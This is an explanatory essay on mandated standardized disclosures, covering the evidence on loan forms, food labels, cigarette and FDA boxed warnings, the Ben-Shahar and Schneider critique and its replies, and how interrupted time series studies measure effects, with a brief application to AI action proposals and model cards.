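# Mandated standardized disclosure formats: their track record, and what it suggests for AI action proposals

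## What is a standardized disclosure, and how is it supposed to work?

A mandated standardized disclosure is a set of facts that a seller, lender, drug maker or other party must give to the people it deals with, in a form chosen by a regulator. Examples include the nutrition panel on a food package, the health warning on a cigarette pack, and the cost summary that a bank gives a mortgage applicant. In *Targeting Transparency*, Weil, Graham and Fung (2013) date the method's use in the United States back at least to the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906. The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, who think the whole approach is a failure, describe its aim fairly enough in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014). People who face complex decisions have to deal with specialists, and disclosure is meant to help them choose sensibly and to keep the specialists from abusing their position.

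A standardized disclosure combines an obligation to disclose with prescribed content and a prescribed layout. US mortgage lending has all three. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule *§ 1026.37 Content of disclosures for certain mortgage transactions (Loan Estimate)*, the creditor "shall disclose" a list of items about each loan. The rule prescribes even the form's title, "Loan Estimate", and a sentence telling borrowers to save the form and compare it with a later one. There is a model form for the layout, and the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1026.37*, generally bars lenders from modifying it, even where an item doesn't apply to the loan.

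A standardized disclosure has a fixed format, meaning that someone other than the discloser sets its content, order and layout. The discloser is the party that must give the information, usually a firm, though it could also be an AI system that asks permission to act. The reader is the person the disclosure is meant for, whether or not they read it.

A disclosure without prescribed content and layout is free-form. A website's privacy policy is the usual example. The company tells visitors something about their data but chooses the words, order and length. Advertising is also voluntary, although the law may regulate parts of an advertisement. Under CFPB rules, a US lender that advertises an interest rate must state it as an annual percentage rate (a standard yearly measure of what credit costs) and, if the rate can rise, say so. The lender doesn't have to explain how far the rate could rise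 or how that would affect the payments.

A product rule applies to the product itself and takes the decision away from the buyer. Weil and colleagues give mercury in food as an example of something to ban, because people would respond to a label in different ways and some would keep eating it. Regulators can also use both tools on one product. For example, the US government revised the fuel-economy labels on new cars and also raised the fuel-economy standards that manufacturers must meet. The law professor Ryan Bubb points out in *TMI?* (2015) that officials could predict the effect of the standards fairly well, but admitted that they might not learn how the labels changed purchases until the labels were on the market.

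### What a fixed format is meant to prevent

*Disclosure*, a research review by Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman (2014), finds that most disclosure rules deal with situations where one side knows more than the other and arguably has different interests. The better-informed side might lie or, less obviously, use selective emphasis, which means steering the other side's decision by what it stresses, plays down or leaves out, without saying anything false.

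Suppose a brochure advertises a 10,000 dollar loan for "only 240 dollars a month", in large type. The loan runs for five years, so the borrower will pay back 14,400 dollars. Everything in the brochure is true, but that total doesn't appear in it. Another lender asks 330 dollars a month for three years, which sounds worse but totals only 11,880 dollars. These figures are invented, but Stango and Zinman (2011) argue in *Fuzzy Math, Disclosure Regulation, and Market Outcomes* that real lenders market low monthly payments and obscure interest rates because consumers tend to underestimate the cost of borrowing when they see no rate.

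People mostly don't treat silence as bad news, though in theory doing so could protect them. If a lender doesn't print the total cost, readers could infer that it is high, because the lender would have printed a low one. Loewenstein and colleagues give an example from film. Studios withhold a film from critics when they expect bad reviews, and audiences should infer that the film is bad. Yet these films at first do better than films that critics saw early and panned.

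A fixed format puts the total cost in the same place on every lender's form, whether or not it makes the loan look good. The regulator, rather than the lender, decides what to emphasize, and can also get it wrong. In *Disclosure and Simplification as Regulatory Tools*, official guidance to US agencies, Sunstein (2010) warns that a summary may overemphasize isolated aspects of a product and distract from what matters most.

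Standardized disclosure also depends on someone being able to check the answers. An inspector can measure the calories in a burger, but nobody can verify that a doctor sincerely believes a patient is right for a clinical trial. Loewenstein and colleagues note that in such a case, a rule can at most make the doctor disclose the referral fee.

### Three routes to an effect

The most obvious way for a disclosure to work is by changing readers' decisions. If enough readers decide differently, disclosers lose business and improve. In the textbook case, restaurants in Los Angeles had to post hygiene grades, customers shifted towards the cleaner ones, and kitchens got cleaner.

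A second route is reformulation, in which the discloser changes the product because of what the disclosure would reveal, sometimes before customers react. Weil and colleagues cite chemical companies that cut toxic pollution before the public or the press had reacted to the figures they had to publish. Loewenstein and colleagues think this pattern is common enough to name. They call it the "telltale heart effect", after the Poe story in which a murderer confesses because he imagines that the police can hear his victim's heartbeat. One study they describe tracked the menus of nine American fast-food chains from 2005 to 2011. Restaurants in places with calorie-posting laws added more healthy main dishes than the others did, although most research had found little or no reaction among customers. Average calories per main dish did not diverge between the two groups, apparently because the highest-calorie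 dishes gained calories over the same period.

Loewenstein and colleagues suspect that firms respond to labels their customers ignore because sellers overestimate how much attention the public pays, or feel guilty. They also wonder whether the effect will last once sellers learn that customers aren't paying attention, which seems the right worry. Disclosers can also respond in harmful ways. At a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) workshop on testing disclosures, the economist Ginger Jin described report cards on deaths after heart surgery. According to the summary in the FTC's *Putting Disclosures to the Test* (2016), doctors reported picking healthier patients, and sicker patients ended up with worse outcomes.

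Disclosure can also work through intermediaries, such as journalists, advisers, insurers or comparison sites, who use the data on other people's behalf. A US rule on hazardous chemicals at work has had more effect where a union could interpret the technical information for its members. Intermediaries and hurried shoppers want different things, and Sunstein's guidance distinguishes between a short summary at the point of decision and full, machine-readable data for organizations able to analyse and repackage it.

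### Why small losses add up

The case for most disclosure rules depends on the reader, who has to notice the disclosure, read it, understand it, choose differently because of it, and fare better as a result. Some readers drop out at each step. Here is an invented example with 1,000 borrowers who receive a new loan form.

| Step | Share who get past it | Borrowers remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the form | 70% | 700 |
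| Read it | 60% | 420 |
| Understand it | 70% | 294 |
| Choose a different loan | 50% | 147 |
| Fare better for it | 70% | 103 |

Only about one borrower in ten gains, even though none of these rates looks very bad and it is generous to assume that half of those who understand the form change their loan. If each borrower who gains saves 200 dollars, the average saving over all 1,000 is about 21 dollars. Better wording also helps less than one might hope. If it raised the share who understand the form from 70% to 90% and everything else stayed the same, the number who gain would rise from 103 to 132.

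It is easy to overestimate how many people complete the early steps. In research presented at the FTC workshop, 80% of participants said they had read at least half of the risk notice in an allergy-drug advertisement, but eye tracking showed that most had not. In a CFPB laboratory study, every participant signed an information sheet about privacy rights and payment. The sheet also invited them to initial it if they wanted to hear about future paid studies, and far more did so when they got the sheet at their desks than when they got it at the payment window, a difference that signature counts would not have shown.

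The last step can also fail. In a field experiment at Subway, researchers steered customers towards lower-calorie sandwiches, but the customers made up some of the calories with side dishes and drinks.

### Informing and influencing

All of this assumes a reader who thinks about the disclosure, but Bubb points out that a disclosure can also work on someone who barely does. He borrows psychology's distinction between slow, deliberate thought ("System 2") and fast, automatic reaction ("System 1"). A disclosure in the informing mode supplies facts for a deliberate choice. In the influencing mode, it is meant to move people in a particular direction through a quick, often emotional reaction.

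Cigarette warnings have been designed both to inform and to persuade. A 1984 US law, whose stated purpose was to help people make informed decisions, required packs to carry a short text listing lung cancer, heart disease and other harms. The labels that US regulators designed in 2011 added colour pictures of harms such as diseased lungs, along with the telephone number 1-800-QUIT-NOW, which is hard to read as neutral information.

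One label may work in both modes. When Starbucks had to post calories, average calories per purchase fell by 6%. Surveys found no significant improvement in customers' knowledge of calorie counts, but more customers mentioned calories, health or nutrition when asked what had mattered in their choice. Bubb takes this as a hint that the posting worked at least partly by making people think about calories. If so, some customers chose differently without understanding the calorie counts any better.

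The drawback of influencing is that it pushes everyone in the same direction. Bubb looked at a survey that asked smokers how many smokers in 100 will die of a smoking-related illness. The correct answer is about 50, and 41.5% of them guessed too low. A frightening picture that raises everyone's estimate brings those people closer to the truth and moves the other 58.5% further from it, whereas the plain number should, in theory, correct errors in both directions. This matters much less if the goal is simply that fewer people smoke. But then the regulator needs good grounds for knowing what people ought to choose, and Bubb thinks a regulator with such grounds will often do better with a ban or a product rule. Bubb also uses the distinction between the two modes to argue that critics of disclosure have mostly refuted only the informing one.

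### How researchers measure the effect

Comprehension tests are the cheapest kind of evidence. Researchers show people a disclosure and ask questions about it. Some fields have a pass mark. An American standard for safety symbols, for example, requires that at least 85% of participants understand the symbol and that no more than 5% make a critical confusion. For new US mortgage forms, researchers held 18 rounds of interviews and then had 858 people, in 20 locations, answer questions and compare loans using either the old forms or the new ones. Participants look at the form because they are asked to, so these tests don't measure whether people would notice it on their own, and they reveal little about whether people would read it. Some studies also ask what people would choose. Loewenstein and colleagues expect these to overstate real reactions, since saying that one will act is easier than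 acting.

In a field experiment, researchers give the disclosure to a random selection of real customers and compare their decisions with those of other customers. Loewenstein and colleagues review one in which some older Americans choosing a Medicare drug plan got a letter with standardized, personal cost comparisons. In the letter group, 28% switched plans, compared with 17% in the comparison group, and predicted costs fell by about $100 a year on average. Random assignment makes this strong evidence about how readers respond, but it is little evidence about disclosers, because an insurer has no reason to redesign a plan when only a sample of customers sees the comparison. As of 2014, Loewenstein and colleagues knew of no field experiment that measured the effects on both sides of a market at once.

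Cut-off comparisons use rules that apply only above or below a threshold. If lenders must give a form with loans under $50,000, borrowers at $49,900 and $50,100 should be much alike, so a sudden jump in outcomes at the threshold probably comes from the form. The estimate applies only to loans near the threshold, and it is unreliable if lenders move loans above $50,000 to avoid the rule. When foods above a certain sugar level must carry a warning, movement across the threshold is itself a useful finding, because it means manufacturers are reformulating.

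Many rules reach a whole country on one day, which leaves nobody to compare with. Researchers then often use an interrupted time series: they project the trend from before the rule forward and compare it with what happened afterwards. The usual tool is segmented regression, which fits one line before the rule and lets it shift and bend when the rule arrives. In the notation of *Evaluation of a quality improvement intervention for obstetric and neonatal care*, lightly relabelled, the equation is

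Yₜ = β₀ + β₁ × time + β₂ × rule + β₃ × time since rule + error

Yₜ is the outcome in month t. "Time" counts months from the start of the data, "rule" is 0 before the rule takes effect and 1 afterward, and "time since rule" is 0 until the rule takes effect and then counts the months. β₀ is the starting level, and β₁ is the monthly trend before the rule. β₂ is the change in level, meaning the immediate jump or drop when the rule takes effect. β₃ is the change in trend, meaning the difference between the monthly trend after the rule and the trend before it.

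Suppose prescriptions for a drug start at 1,000 a month and rise by 10 every month until a warning is issued in month 24. Suppose also that β₂, the immediate change, is −60 and β₃, the change in monthly growth, is −5. By month 30, the old trend would have reached 1,300 prescriptions, but the model predicts 1,210. The immediate drop accounts for 60 of the 90 fewer prescriptions, and six months of slower growth account for the other 30.

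The meaning of β₂ in a published study depends on how the study codes time. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) writes the last term as time since the start of the study multiplied by the rule variable. With the same prescriptions, β₂ would then be +60, because it measures the gap between the two lines extended back to month 0. A reader who mistook it for the change when the rule took effect would report a rise instead of a drop.

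Their example is Italy's ban on smoking in public places in January 2005, after which hospital admissions for acute coronary events fell by 11%. They advise researchers to decide before looking at the outcome data whether they expect a change in level, in trend or in both, because otherwise random variation can be mistaken for an effect. Seasonal patterns can distort a short series. Other changes at about the same time are a harder problem. Italian hospitals, for instance, had been phasing in a new test for heart damage since 2000, which could have changed how many coronary events doctors recorded. One remedy is to run the same analysis on a group or an outcome that the rule could not have affected, and check whether it changes too.

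## Why do critics say mandated disclosure fails, and what are the replies?

Some critics think so few readers get from a disclosure to a better decision that no redesign can fix the problem. Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) make the best-known case for this view in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, which they published in final form in 2011 and followed with a book, *More Than You Wanted to Know*. They searched the statutes of California, Michigan and Illinois and found several hundred disclosure laws. State and federal laws require disclosures from pawnshops, dog breeders, car-towing companies and immigration consultants as well as from lenders and doctors. To judge whether such laws work, they relied on other people's studies, mostly of consumer credit, consent to medical treatment and standard contract terms. Disclosures in those areas are long, so the findings may not fully apply to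 a letter grade or a warning symbol.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider accept that people need information and often use it well. They object only to mandated disclosure as a way of regulating.

Their case has four main premises. People avoid making decisions, so they also avoid the reading those decisions require. Complex choices stay complex, however well the form is written. Disclosures pile up until nobody could read them all. And lawmakers keep adding more because disclosure looks free. Much of the later argument has been about a further assumption, that a disclosure works only if readers understand it well. Many of the replies appeared in The Regulatory Review's *Is Mandatory Disclosure Helping Consumers?* (2015), a series of seven essays about the book.

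### Avoiding decisions

Disclosure law seems to be designed for people who cherish decisions and make them meticulously. Ben-Shahar and Schneider call such a person *homo arbiter* and think hardly anyone is like that. Bubb summarizes their evidence. In one study, half of patients wanted the doctor to choose their treatment. Employees put off joining company retirement plans for years and lose their employers' contributions, and in another study they typically spent less than an hour choosing their investments. Even Richard Posner, a judge and a leading scholar of law and economics, said of his home-loan papers, "I didn't read, I just signed." Ben-Shahar and Schneider don't blame him, because people have better things to do. To show how much time reading every disclosure would take, their book describes an imaginary man who tries it and barely gets through breakfast.

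A more recent experiment by Svirsky (2025) shows that having to click a button can be enough to keep people from learning what they are agreeing to. Participants chose between a 50-cent bonus and no bonus, knowing that one of the two options would mean giving out their Facebook profile. They could click a button to find out which. Most (56%) didn't click, and only 40% ended up keeping their profile private, although Svirsky also found people willing to give up nearly an hour's wages for that privacy. The result counts against any disclosure that readers have to open, but less clearly against a fixed format that prints the awkward fact beside the price, where avoiding it takes more effort.

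Lauren Willis, a law professor, argues in The Regulatory Review that Ben-Shahar and Schneider blame disclosure for a problem that lies in the decisions themselves. People dislike burdensome decisions, whether or not they come with a disclosure. Nobody wants to choose among 30 prescription drug plans when they can't know what medicines they will need. The Medicare experiment described earlier fits her argument quite well, since more people switched plans when they received a letter comparing the options, and some of them had apparently been avoiding the work of comparison more than the decision itself.

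Bubb replies that the premise counts only against disclosures meant to inform, because a disclosure meant to influence people can work even if they don't read it carefully. Bubb thinks the book barely engages with this possibility. Its two examples of the psychological approach are both summaries of how customers use a product, which Bubb also counts as disclosures meant to inform. But this reply defends only some disclosures, and it defends them as ways to influence people rather than inform them. Someone who defends a picture warning on cigarette packs this way can no longer say that it merely helps smokers make up their own minds.

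### Making the complex simple

The usual remedy for an unread form is to make it shorter and clearer, but Ben-Shahar and Schneider object that "the complex isn't simple and can't easily be made so." Their main example is the annual percentage rate, probably the most successful attempt to express a loan's cost as one number. Borrowers can use it to compare thirty-year loans at fixed rates. But it isn't enough for them to decide whether to take a longer loan with lower monthly payments and a higher rate, or whether to accept a penalty for early repayment in exchange for a cheaper loan. Nor can they use it to predict how an adjustable rate will change.

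Critics also cite the history of the Truth in Lending Act. Congress passed it in 1968 and a law to simplify it in 1980, but reformers made the same complaints again after the 2008 financial crisis. This history is weaker evidence than it looks, because governments also keep revising building codes, and few people conclude that building codes don't work.

A better test is the experiment in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (Ben-Shahar and Chilton, 2016), which varied only the presentation of a privacy notice. A market research firm ran an online survey about risky sexual behaviour. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*, the survey purported to be part of an effort to develop treatments for sexually transmitted diseases. Respondents saw one of six versions of the notice, except for a control group, which saw a blank screen. Every version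 described the same alarming policy, under which the researchers would sell the data, give it to insurers and not keep it locked up. One version followed all the recommended practices, such as clear titles, concrete examples and a readable font, and another followed none. The experiment also tested a warning box, which briefly listed the practices that people would least expect.

Ben-Shahar and Chilton measured whether respondents understood the notice, how willing they were to reveal personal information, and what they believed their rights were. Simplification had "little or no effect" on any of the three. The working paper's abstract, reprinted in Public Citizen's *Ben-Shahar & Chilton Study Finds Simplifying Privacy Disclosures Doesn’t Help*, makes the stronger claim that none of the techniques informed people or affected their behaviour. Respondents were pleased with the policy, including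 those who had seen the blank screen.

Ben-Shahar had already argued in print that privacy notices are useless, and he and Chilton expected readers to distrust a result that agreed with him. So they circulated a draft of the paper before collecting any data, which makes it harder to suspect them of choosing the analysis after seeing the data.

The online survey is good evidence that clearer wording won't make a notice effective once people have learned to skip it. But respondents could not switch to a rival survey with a better privacy policy, and some may have assumed that answering could do them no harm. Fixed formats for loans or food are meant to help people compare products, and the experiment gave respondents nothing to compare. It also included no firms, yet Ben-Shahar (2017) testified to Congress that his research showed simplified privacy disclosures would have no effect on consumers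 or on the companies that collect their data. The claim about companies goes well beyond what a survey of consumers could show.

Other online experiments did find effects. *Now that you mention it* (Marreiros, Tonin and colleagues, 2017) found that people revealed less sensitive information when the survey brought up privacy, even if it highlighted reassuring facts about how companies treat privacy. That looks like Bubb's influencing mode, since good news about privacy should have made informed readers more relaxed. *How click requirements and warnings affect users’ willingness to disclose personal information* (Epstein and Zankich) randomly assigned 1,500 people, nearly all from the United States and India, to different warnings or none before asking whether they had behaved inappropriately. Strong warnings reduced admissions more than weak ones, and a commonly used terms-of-service warning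 made no difference. The null result seems to hold for ordinary notices, and perhaps for mild warnings, but not for every warning.

Disclosure can fail even when people read it. In an experiment by Lior Strahilevitz and Matthew Kugler, 1,441 American users of social media and email read either vague or explicit excerpts from Facebook's and Google's privacy policies. There was evidence that participants read closely, yet the level of detail made no measurable difference. Many found the practices highly intrusive but still believed they had agreed to them, apparently because they relied on what they already assumed companies were allowed to do. This is a harder problem for disclosure than laziness because clearer wording doesn't fix it.

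Reviews of the wider literature are more encouraging about comprehension. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer comprehension* (2019), a review for the British government, lists standardized summary tables and shorter text among promising ways to help people understand contract terms and privacy policies. But comprehension is only one step toward a good decision. Ben-Shahar and Schneider grant that some disclosures improve it, though they say the improvement falls well short of what is needed.

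A study of salad dressing sales by the economist Alan Mathios, which Bubb cites, also challenges the critics. Before a 1990 US law made nutrition labels compulsory, producers typically put them on low-fat dressings and left them off fatty ones. Once every bottle had to carry a label, sales of the fattest dressings fell significantly. The label was a plain table of numbers, and some shoppers evidently used it.

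### Fifty forms at one closing

Ben-Shahar and Schneider distinguish overload from accumulation. Overload means too much information in one disclosure, and a good designer can reduce it. Accumulation means that people encounter far too many disclosures to attend to them all, even if each is readable alone.

The critics' example is the US mortgage, which *The Futility of Cost Benefit Analysis in Financial Disclosure Regulation* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2014) discusses at length. After the financial crisis the CFPB designed new mortgage forms and tested them carefully, and the critics agree that the forms were an admirable improvement. But at closing, the meeting where the parties sign, a borrower gets about fifty forms, and only one is the CFPB's. The others cover subjects such as insurance, tax, privacy and fraud. The stack easily passes a hundred pages, so a borrower who spent an hour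 reading it would have about 36 seconds a page.

Different laws require different disclosure forms, and nobody has the authority to reduce the total number. Ben-Shahar and Schneider compare attention to a common pasture. Each lawmaker who adds a form leaves readers with less attention for the others, but considers only the problem the new form is meant to solve. Even an excellent form can do harm if it draws attention away from something more important.

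The argument also adds to the doubts about comprehension tests, which show participants one form without the other forty-nine.

The example is a little unfair to the CFPB, which also requires lenders to send the Loan Estimate soon after the application, when a borrower can still go elsewhere. Sending forms at different times can leave people with fewer to read at once, even if the total number stays the same. Eric Orts, another contributor to The Regulatory Review, objects that the critics confuse disclosures required by law with terms that companies write for their own benefit. The book has a picture of the enormous scroll of iTunes terms, but Apple's lawyers wrote many of those terms to protect the company, and repealing disclosure laws wouldn't remove them. Margaret Radin makes a similar point in an essay whose abstract appears on Private Law Theory. Many disclosure rules exist because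 of what firms do when they are free to design their own fine print, and readers cope no better with that fine print than with mandated disclosures.

Still, none of these replies shows that people can attend to fifty forms. Accumulation seems the hardest of the four premises to answer, at least for documents that arrive together. It applies less obviously to a symbol that takes a second to read and appears on the product the reader is about to buy.

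### Why lawmakers keep adding more

According to Ben-Shahar and Schneider, disclosure laws pass easily, sometimes unanimously. The laws appeal both to people who want consumers protected and to people who dislike heavier regulation, and companies would rather disclose than have the government restrict what they sell. The costs hardly show in public budgets. Lawmakers therefore respond to each scandal by adding new disclosures and lengthening old ones, so even a successful simplification won't last.

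These critics therefore conclude that there should be a presumption against mandated disclosure. They compare it to bloodletting, which doctors were right to give up even for diseases they couldn't yet cure. If a disclosure requirement has no effect, repealing it does no harm and may force lawmakers to deal with the underlying problem.

Willis accepts much of the book's criticism of disclosure but draws the opposite conclusion, that more regulation is needed. She calls disclosure a fig leaf for not regulating. In an example she takes from the book, a car dealer hands over the keys before a lender has approved the financing. The buyer, whose old car may already be gone, later learns that the deal has fallen through or that the loan will cost more. A clearer form wouldn't help much, and Willis would change the law that permits the transaction. Repealing disclosure rules and changing nothing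 else would help this buyer even less.

Bubb objects to the presumption itself, arguing that general rules for or against a whole category of regulation cut analysis short and that officials should test which disclosures work. This advice is sensible but doesn't quite answer the political argument. If lawmakers add disclosures regardless of the evidence, better evidence may not restrain them, which is why Ben-Shahar and Schneider want something blunter.

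Two financial regulators have taken a position between these. In *Disclosure: Why It Shouldn't Be the Default* (2019), the Australian Securities and Investments Commission and the Dutch Authority for the Financial Markets concluded that disclosure is necessary but not sufficient to protect consumers. Calling it insufficient was a major concession from agencies that had relied on disclosure for years. Ben-Shahar and Schneider would dispute that it is necessary.

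### What should count as failure?

Craswell (2013), in *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures*, says he agrees with roughly 85% of what Ben-Shahar and Schneider say, but he disagrees with how they reach their verdict. By his count, they require nine things to go right: lawmakers must pick the right problem, remedy, facts and enforcement; firms must interpret the rule correctly; and readers must find the information, understand it, remember it and work out what it implies. Ben-Shahar and Schneider then cite studies showing trouble at one step or another and conclude that disclosure fails.

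But each step can succeed for some people and not for others. One study they cite found that only 22% of consumers could correctly calculate the net carbohydrates in two slices of low-carb bread. Craswell points out that the label may have helped that 22%. It may also have helped fewer, since some of them could have known already. Whether a partial success is worthwhile depends on its cost. The invented loan form in the previous section saved borrowers 21 dollars on average, although few of them gained. It would be worthwhile if its cost to everyone involved came to 10 dollars per loan, but not if it came to 40.

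Disclosure can confuse people. Craswell describes a test by Cornelia Pechmann of an advertisement in which the delivery company UPS truthfully claimed to be cheaper than Federal Express for delivery by 10:30 the next morning. Of viewers, 37% wrongly concluded that UPS was also cheaper for delivery by 5 p.m. A small-print disclaimer cut that to 29%, but it also cut the share who correctly understood the morning price from 47% to 33%. Craswell would weigh such effects by how much each belief matters, so a small gain in knowledge of a fatal side effect could outweigh a lot of confusion about something minor. He found that none of the studies the critics cite did this weighing and came out against disclosure. Their claim that the drawbacks generally far outweigh the benefits therefore lacks direct support, although this doesn't show that the benefits are larger.

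Craswell also complains that the critics leave out firms. He separates static disclosure, which helps buyers choose among existing products, from dynamic disclosure, which gives sellers a reason to improve them. Let *s* be the true safety of a product and *r* the safety that a buyer believes it has. A static disclosure succeeds if it moves *r* closer to *s*. A seller deciding whether to make a safer product cares instead about how much *r* will change when *s* changes, written ∂r/∂s, which is ideally 1.

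Suppose a car scores 60 for safety and buyers know it. The maker could raise the score to 70, but buyers would notice only 2 points of the improvement. Then ∂r/∂s is 0.2, and the maker gets credit for only a fifth of the improvement, even though buyers know the current car's score. The goals of informing buyers and rewarding improvements can also conflict. If every food package said that high sodium is dangerous, more people might learn of the risk, but the identical warnings could make them less aware of which brand has less salt.

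In The Regulatory Review, Ginger Jin gives examples of firms that improved although their customers hardly reacted. After Medicare published ratings of dialysis clinics, patient deaths fell at the clinics with poor ratings, but the ratings had no effect on patient numbers overall. Some of that fall could be luck, since a clinic that has an unusually bad year will often do better the next year anyway. The water company example is more persuasive. Few households can change their water supplier, yet when large utilities had to disclose contaminant levels, their total violations fell by 30 to 44% and severe health violations by 40 to 57%.

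Disclosure doesn't automatically make firms improve, either. In the 1980s the FTC considered making lenders disclose, perhaps as a single score, how harshly they could treat borrowers who fell behind. It concluded that lenders wouldn't compete for a good score, because the most lenient lender would attract the borrowers most likely to default. The FTC banned the worst practices instead.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider answered their critics in The Regulatory Review's *Response to Disclosurites*. They say their book is only about one party to a transaction informing the other, so its argument isn't directed against companies reporting emissions to a government. They accept that disclosure has had a few modest successes but think its major failures far outweigh them. By contrast, Fung, Graham and Weil examined eight disclosure policies in detail in their 2007 book *Full Disclosure* and judged six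 of them moderately or highly effective. Bubb rightly doubts that three-quarters of all disclosure rules work, because the eight policies weren't chosen at random. The critics' cases weren't either, so neither book can be used to estimate how often disclosure fails.

Whether a disclosure counts as a success also depends on who benefits. Ben-Shahar and Schneider suspect that food labels mostly help well-educated people, who need help least, and Willis agrees that disclosure can widen the gap between better-off and worse-off consumers. *Disclosure as Distribution* (Sheff 2013) argues that this question comes before any weighing of costs and benefits, because people differ in how well they can use information and someone has to decide how far they are responsible for their own limitations. Someone who thinks buyers have a right to the facts could also call a disclosure successful even if nobody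 reads it. That position is coherent, but it doesn't support a claim that the disclosure will improve anyone's decisions.

### What the critique predicts

The critique is most useful if evidence could show it to be wrong. The predictions below are inferred from its argument and adjusted for each format. In the table, a numeric label gives quantities for the reader to interpret, and an interpretive label states a judgement, such as "high in sugar".

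| Format | What the critique predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Boxed drug warning | Doctors can understand it, but they see so many warnings that prescribing changes little | A clear and lasting fall in risky prescriptions |
| Loan key-facts statement | Scores rise in tests, but borrowers choose much the same loans | Real borrowers choose cheaper loans |
| Investment key information document | Few investors use it, and a single risk score misleads some who do | Money moves towards cheaper or more suitable products |
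| Numeric food label | Small effects, mostly among educated shoppers | Healthier purchases across all groups |
| Interpretive food label | Somewhat more notice, but a simple verdict confuses some shoppers | Lasting changes in what people buy |
| Picture on a cigarette pack | No better-informed choice; if Bubb is right, smoking may fall anyway | Smokers' beliefs about the risks become more accurate |
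| Model card (a structured document on an AI model's uses, tests and limits) | Developers fill it in unevenly and few users open it | Users choose or use models differently because of it |

Every row needs a separate check for whether companies reformulated their products. If a product improves while its buyers ignore the label, the disclosure has worked even though the critics are right that people don't read it.

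The accumulation problem leads to the clearest prediction about action proposals, in which an AI system describes something it intends to do and a person approves or refuses. Suppose a system sends one person 60 proposals a day and each takes two minutes to read properly. Reading them all would take two hours a day, or perhaps one hour with a better template. On the critics' account, the person will soon stop reading most of them either way, and cutting the number of proposals from 60 to 5 would help more than any change to the template.

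## Do boxed warnings change what doctors prescribe and how patients fare?

A boxed warning is a short statement of a drug's most serious risks, printed inside a border in the prescribing information, the official document on how to use the drug. It is the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) most prominent safety warning. *US Food and Drug Administration black box warnings* (Bindel and Seifert, 2026) dates the format to 1979 and counts 626 drugs with a boxed warning. The FDA requires one when a side effect is serious enough that doctors should weigh it before prescribing the drug, when careful use can prevent a serious harm, or when the agency allows the drug only under restrictions. The discloser is the drug's maker, which submits the text for FDA approval.

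The main reader is the doctor, who can write a prescription without opening the document. Patients may also see the warning. The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, reports that the FDA required the antidepressant box in television and print advertising as well as on labels. *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* (Perrone, 2025) reports a complaint from Steven Fleischman, president of the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists, that he could spend half an hour explaining hormone therapy to a patient, only for the warning to frighten her when she filled the prescription. A boxed warning lists only harms, so a worried patient can't weigh them against the benefits from the warning alone, as she could with a drug facts box that shows both.

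Studies find that prescribing often falls after a boxed warning, so doctors don't seem to simply stop noticing the boxes after seeing hundreds of them, as critics of disclosure would expect. But prescribing tends to fall in ways the FDA didn't ask for, and it is much harder to establish whether patients end up better off.

### What doctors do after a warning

The main review of the older evidence is Dusetzina's 2012 *Impact of FDA Risk Communications on Health Care Utilization and Health Behaviors*. Dusetzina and her colleagues screened 1,432 articles from 1990 to 2010 and kept 49 studies. About half dealt with boxed warnings, and many dealt with public advisories or letters to doctors. A third of the studies concerned antidepressants, so the overall findings depend heavily on one kind of drug. The reviewers grouped the results by what the FDA had advised.

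| The FDA's advice | What happened |
|---|---|
| Monitor patients more closely | No large or lasting change; repeating the advice added little |
| Don't prescribe two drugs together | A gradual decline, usually after more than a year or several warnings |
| Avoid the drug in certain patients | Use fell in those patients and in others as well |
| Use the drug with general caution | Anything from a large response to almost none |

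The decline among patients outside the target group is known as spillover. Dusetzina also found that prescribing changed more for new patients than for people already on a drug, and faster where doctors had an alternative. Prescribing changed even though doctors and patients were largely unaware of the FDA's specific recommendations, which suggests that many people reacted more to the existence of a warning than to its content. This is closer to Bubb's influencing mode than to informing.

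### Montelukast: fewer people start, few stop

*Changes in the Use of Montelukast for Asthma* (Shanmugam, Kesselheim and colleagues, 2026) shows the gap between new and existing patients unusually clearly. Montelukast is a pill for asthma and hay fever. In March 2020 the FDA announced a boxed warning about its psychiatric side effects, including suicidal thoughts, and advised doctors to decide case by case whether asthma patients should take it. The study followed Americans with commercial insurance from October 2017 to December 2022. Each month's sample included everyone older than six who had an asthma diagnosis and had used an inhaled asthma medicine in the past year, which came to between about 600,000 and 750,000 patients. The study used an interrupted time series to analyze the monthly figures.

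Before the warning, about 5.8 of every 1,000 patients who hadn't taken montelukast in the past year started it each month. That rate fell immediately by 1.7, or nearly 30%, and stayed down. At the start of the study, 160 of every 1,000 patients had a current supply of the drug. That number didn't drop suddenly when the warning came out, but it began to fall by about 0.7 a month. By December 2022 it was 151.7, about 5% lower than at the start of the study. In the equation given earlier, the warning's effect appears in β₂ for new users and in β₃ for existing users.

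The 5% figure may understate the change because it compares the end of the series with the beginning. Before the warning, existing use was rising by about 0.2 per 1,000 a month. If that rise had continued, existing use would have reached roughly 172 per 1,000 by the end of 2022, and the gap between that and actual use would be about 12%. But the earlier rise was too small to distinguish from no trend, so the 12% figure deserves little weight.

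The two groups have good reasons to react differently. A doctor choosing a first treatment can pick something else. A patient who has taken montelukast for a year without trouble has some evidence that they won't get the side effect, and stopping could make their asthma worse. Many of these patients got the drug because other treatments had failed. Shanmugam and colleagues also suspect that some doctors and patients never heard about the warning.

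The difference arises partly because existing use depends on new use. When fewer people start a drug, the number taking it falls slowly even if the warning leads nobody to quit. New use fell by up to 1.4 starters a month per 1,000 asthma patients (1.7 per 1,000 among the roughly 84% who weren't taking the drug), while the monthly trend in existing use worsened by only 0.9 per 1,000. The drop in starters could therefore explain the whole decline, and hardly anyone already on montelukast may have stopped because of the warning.

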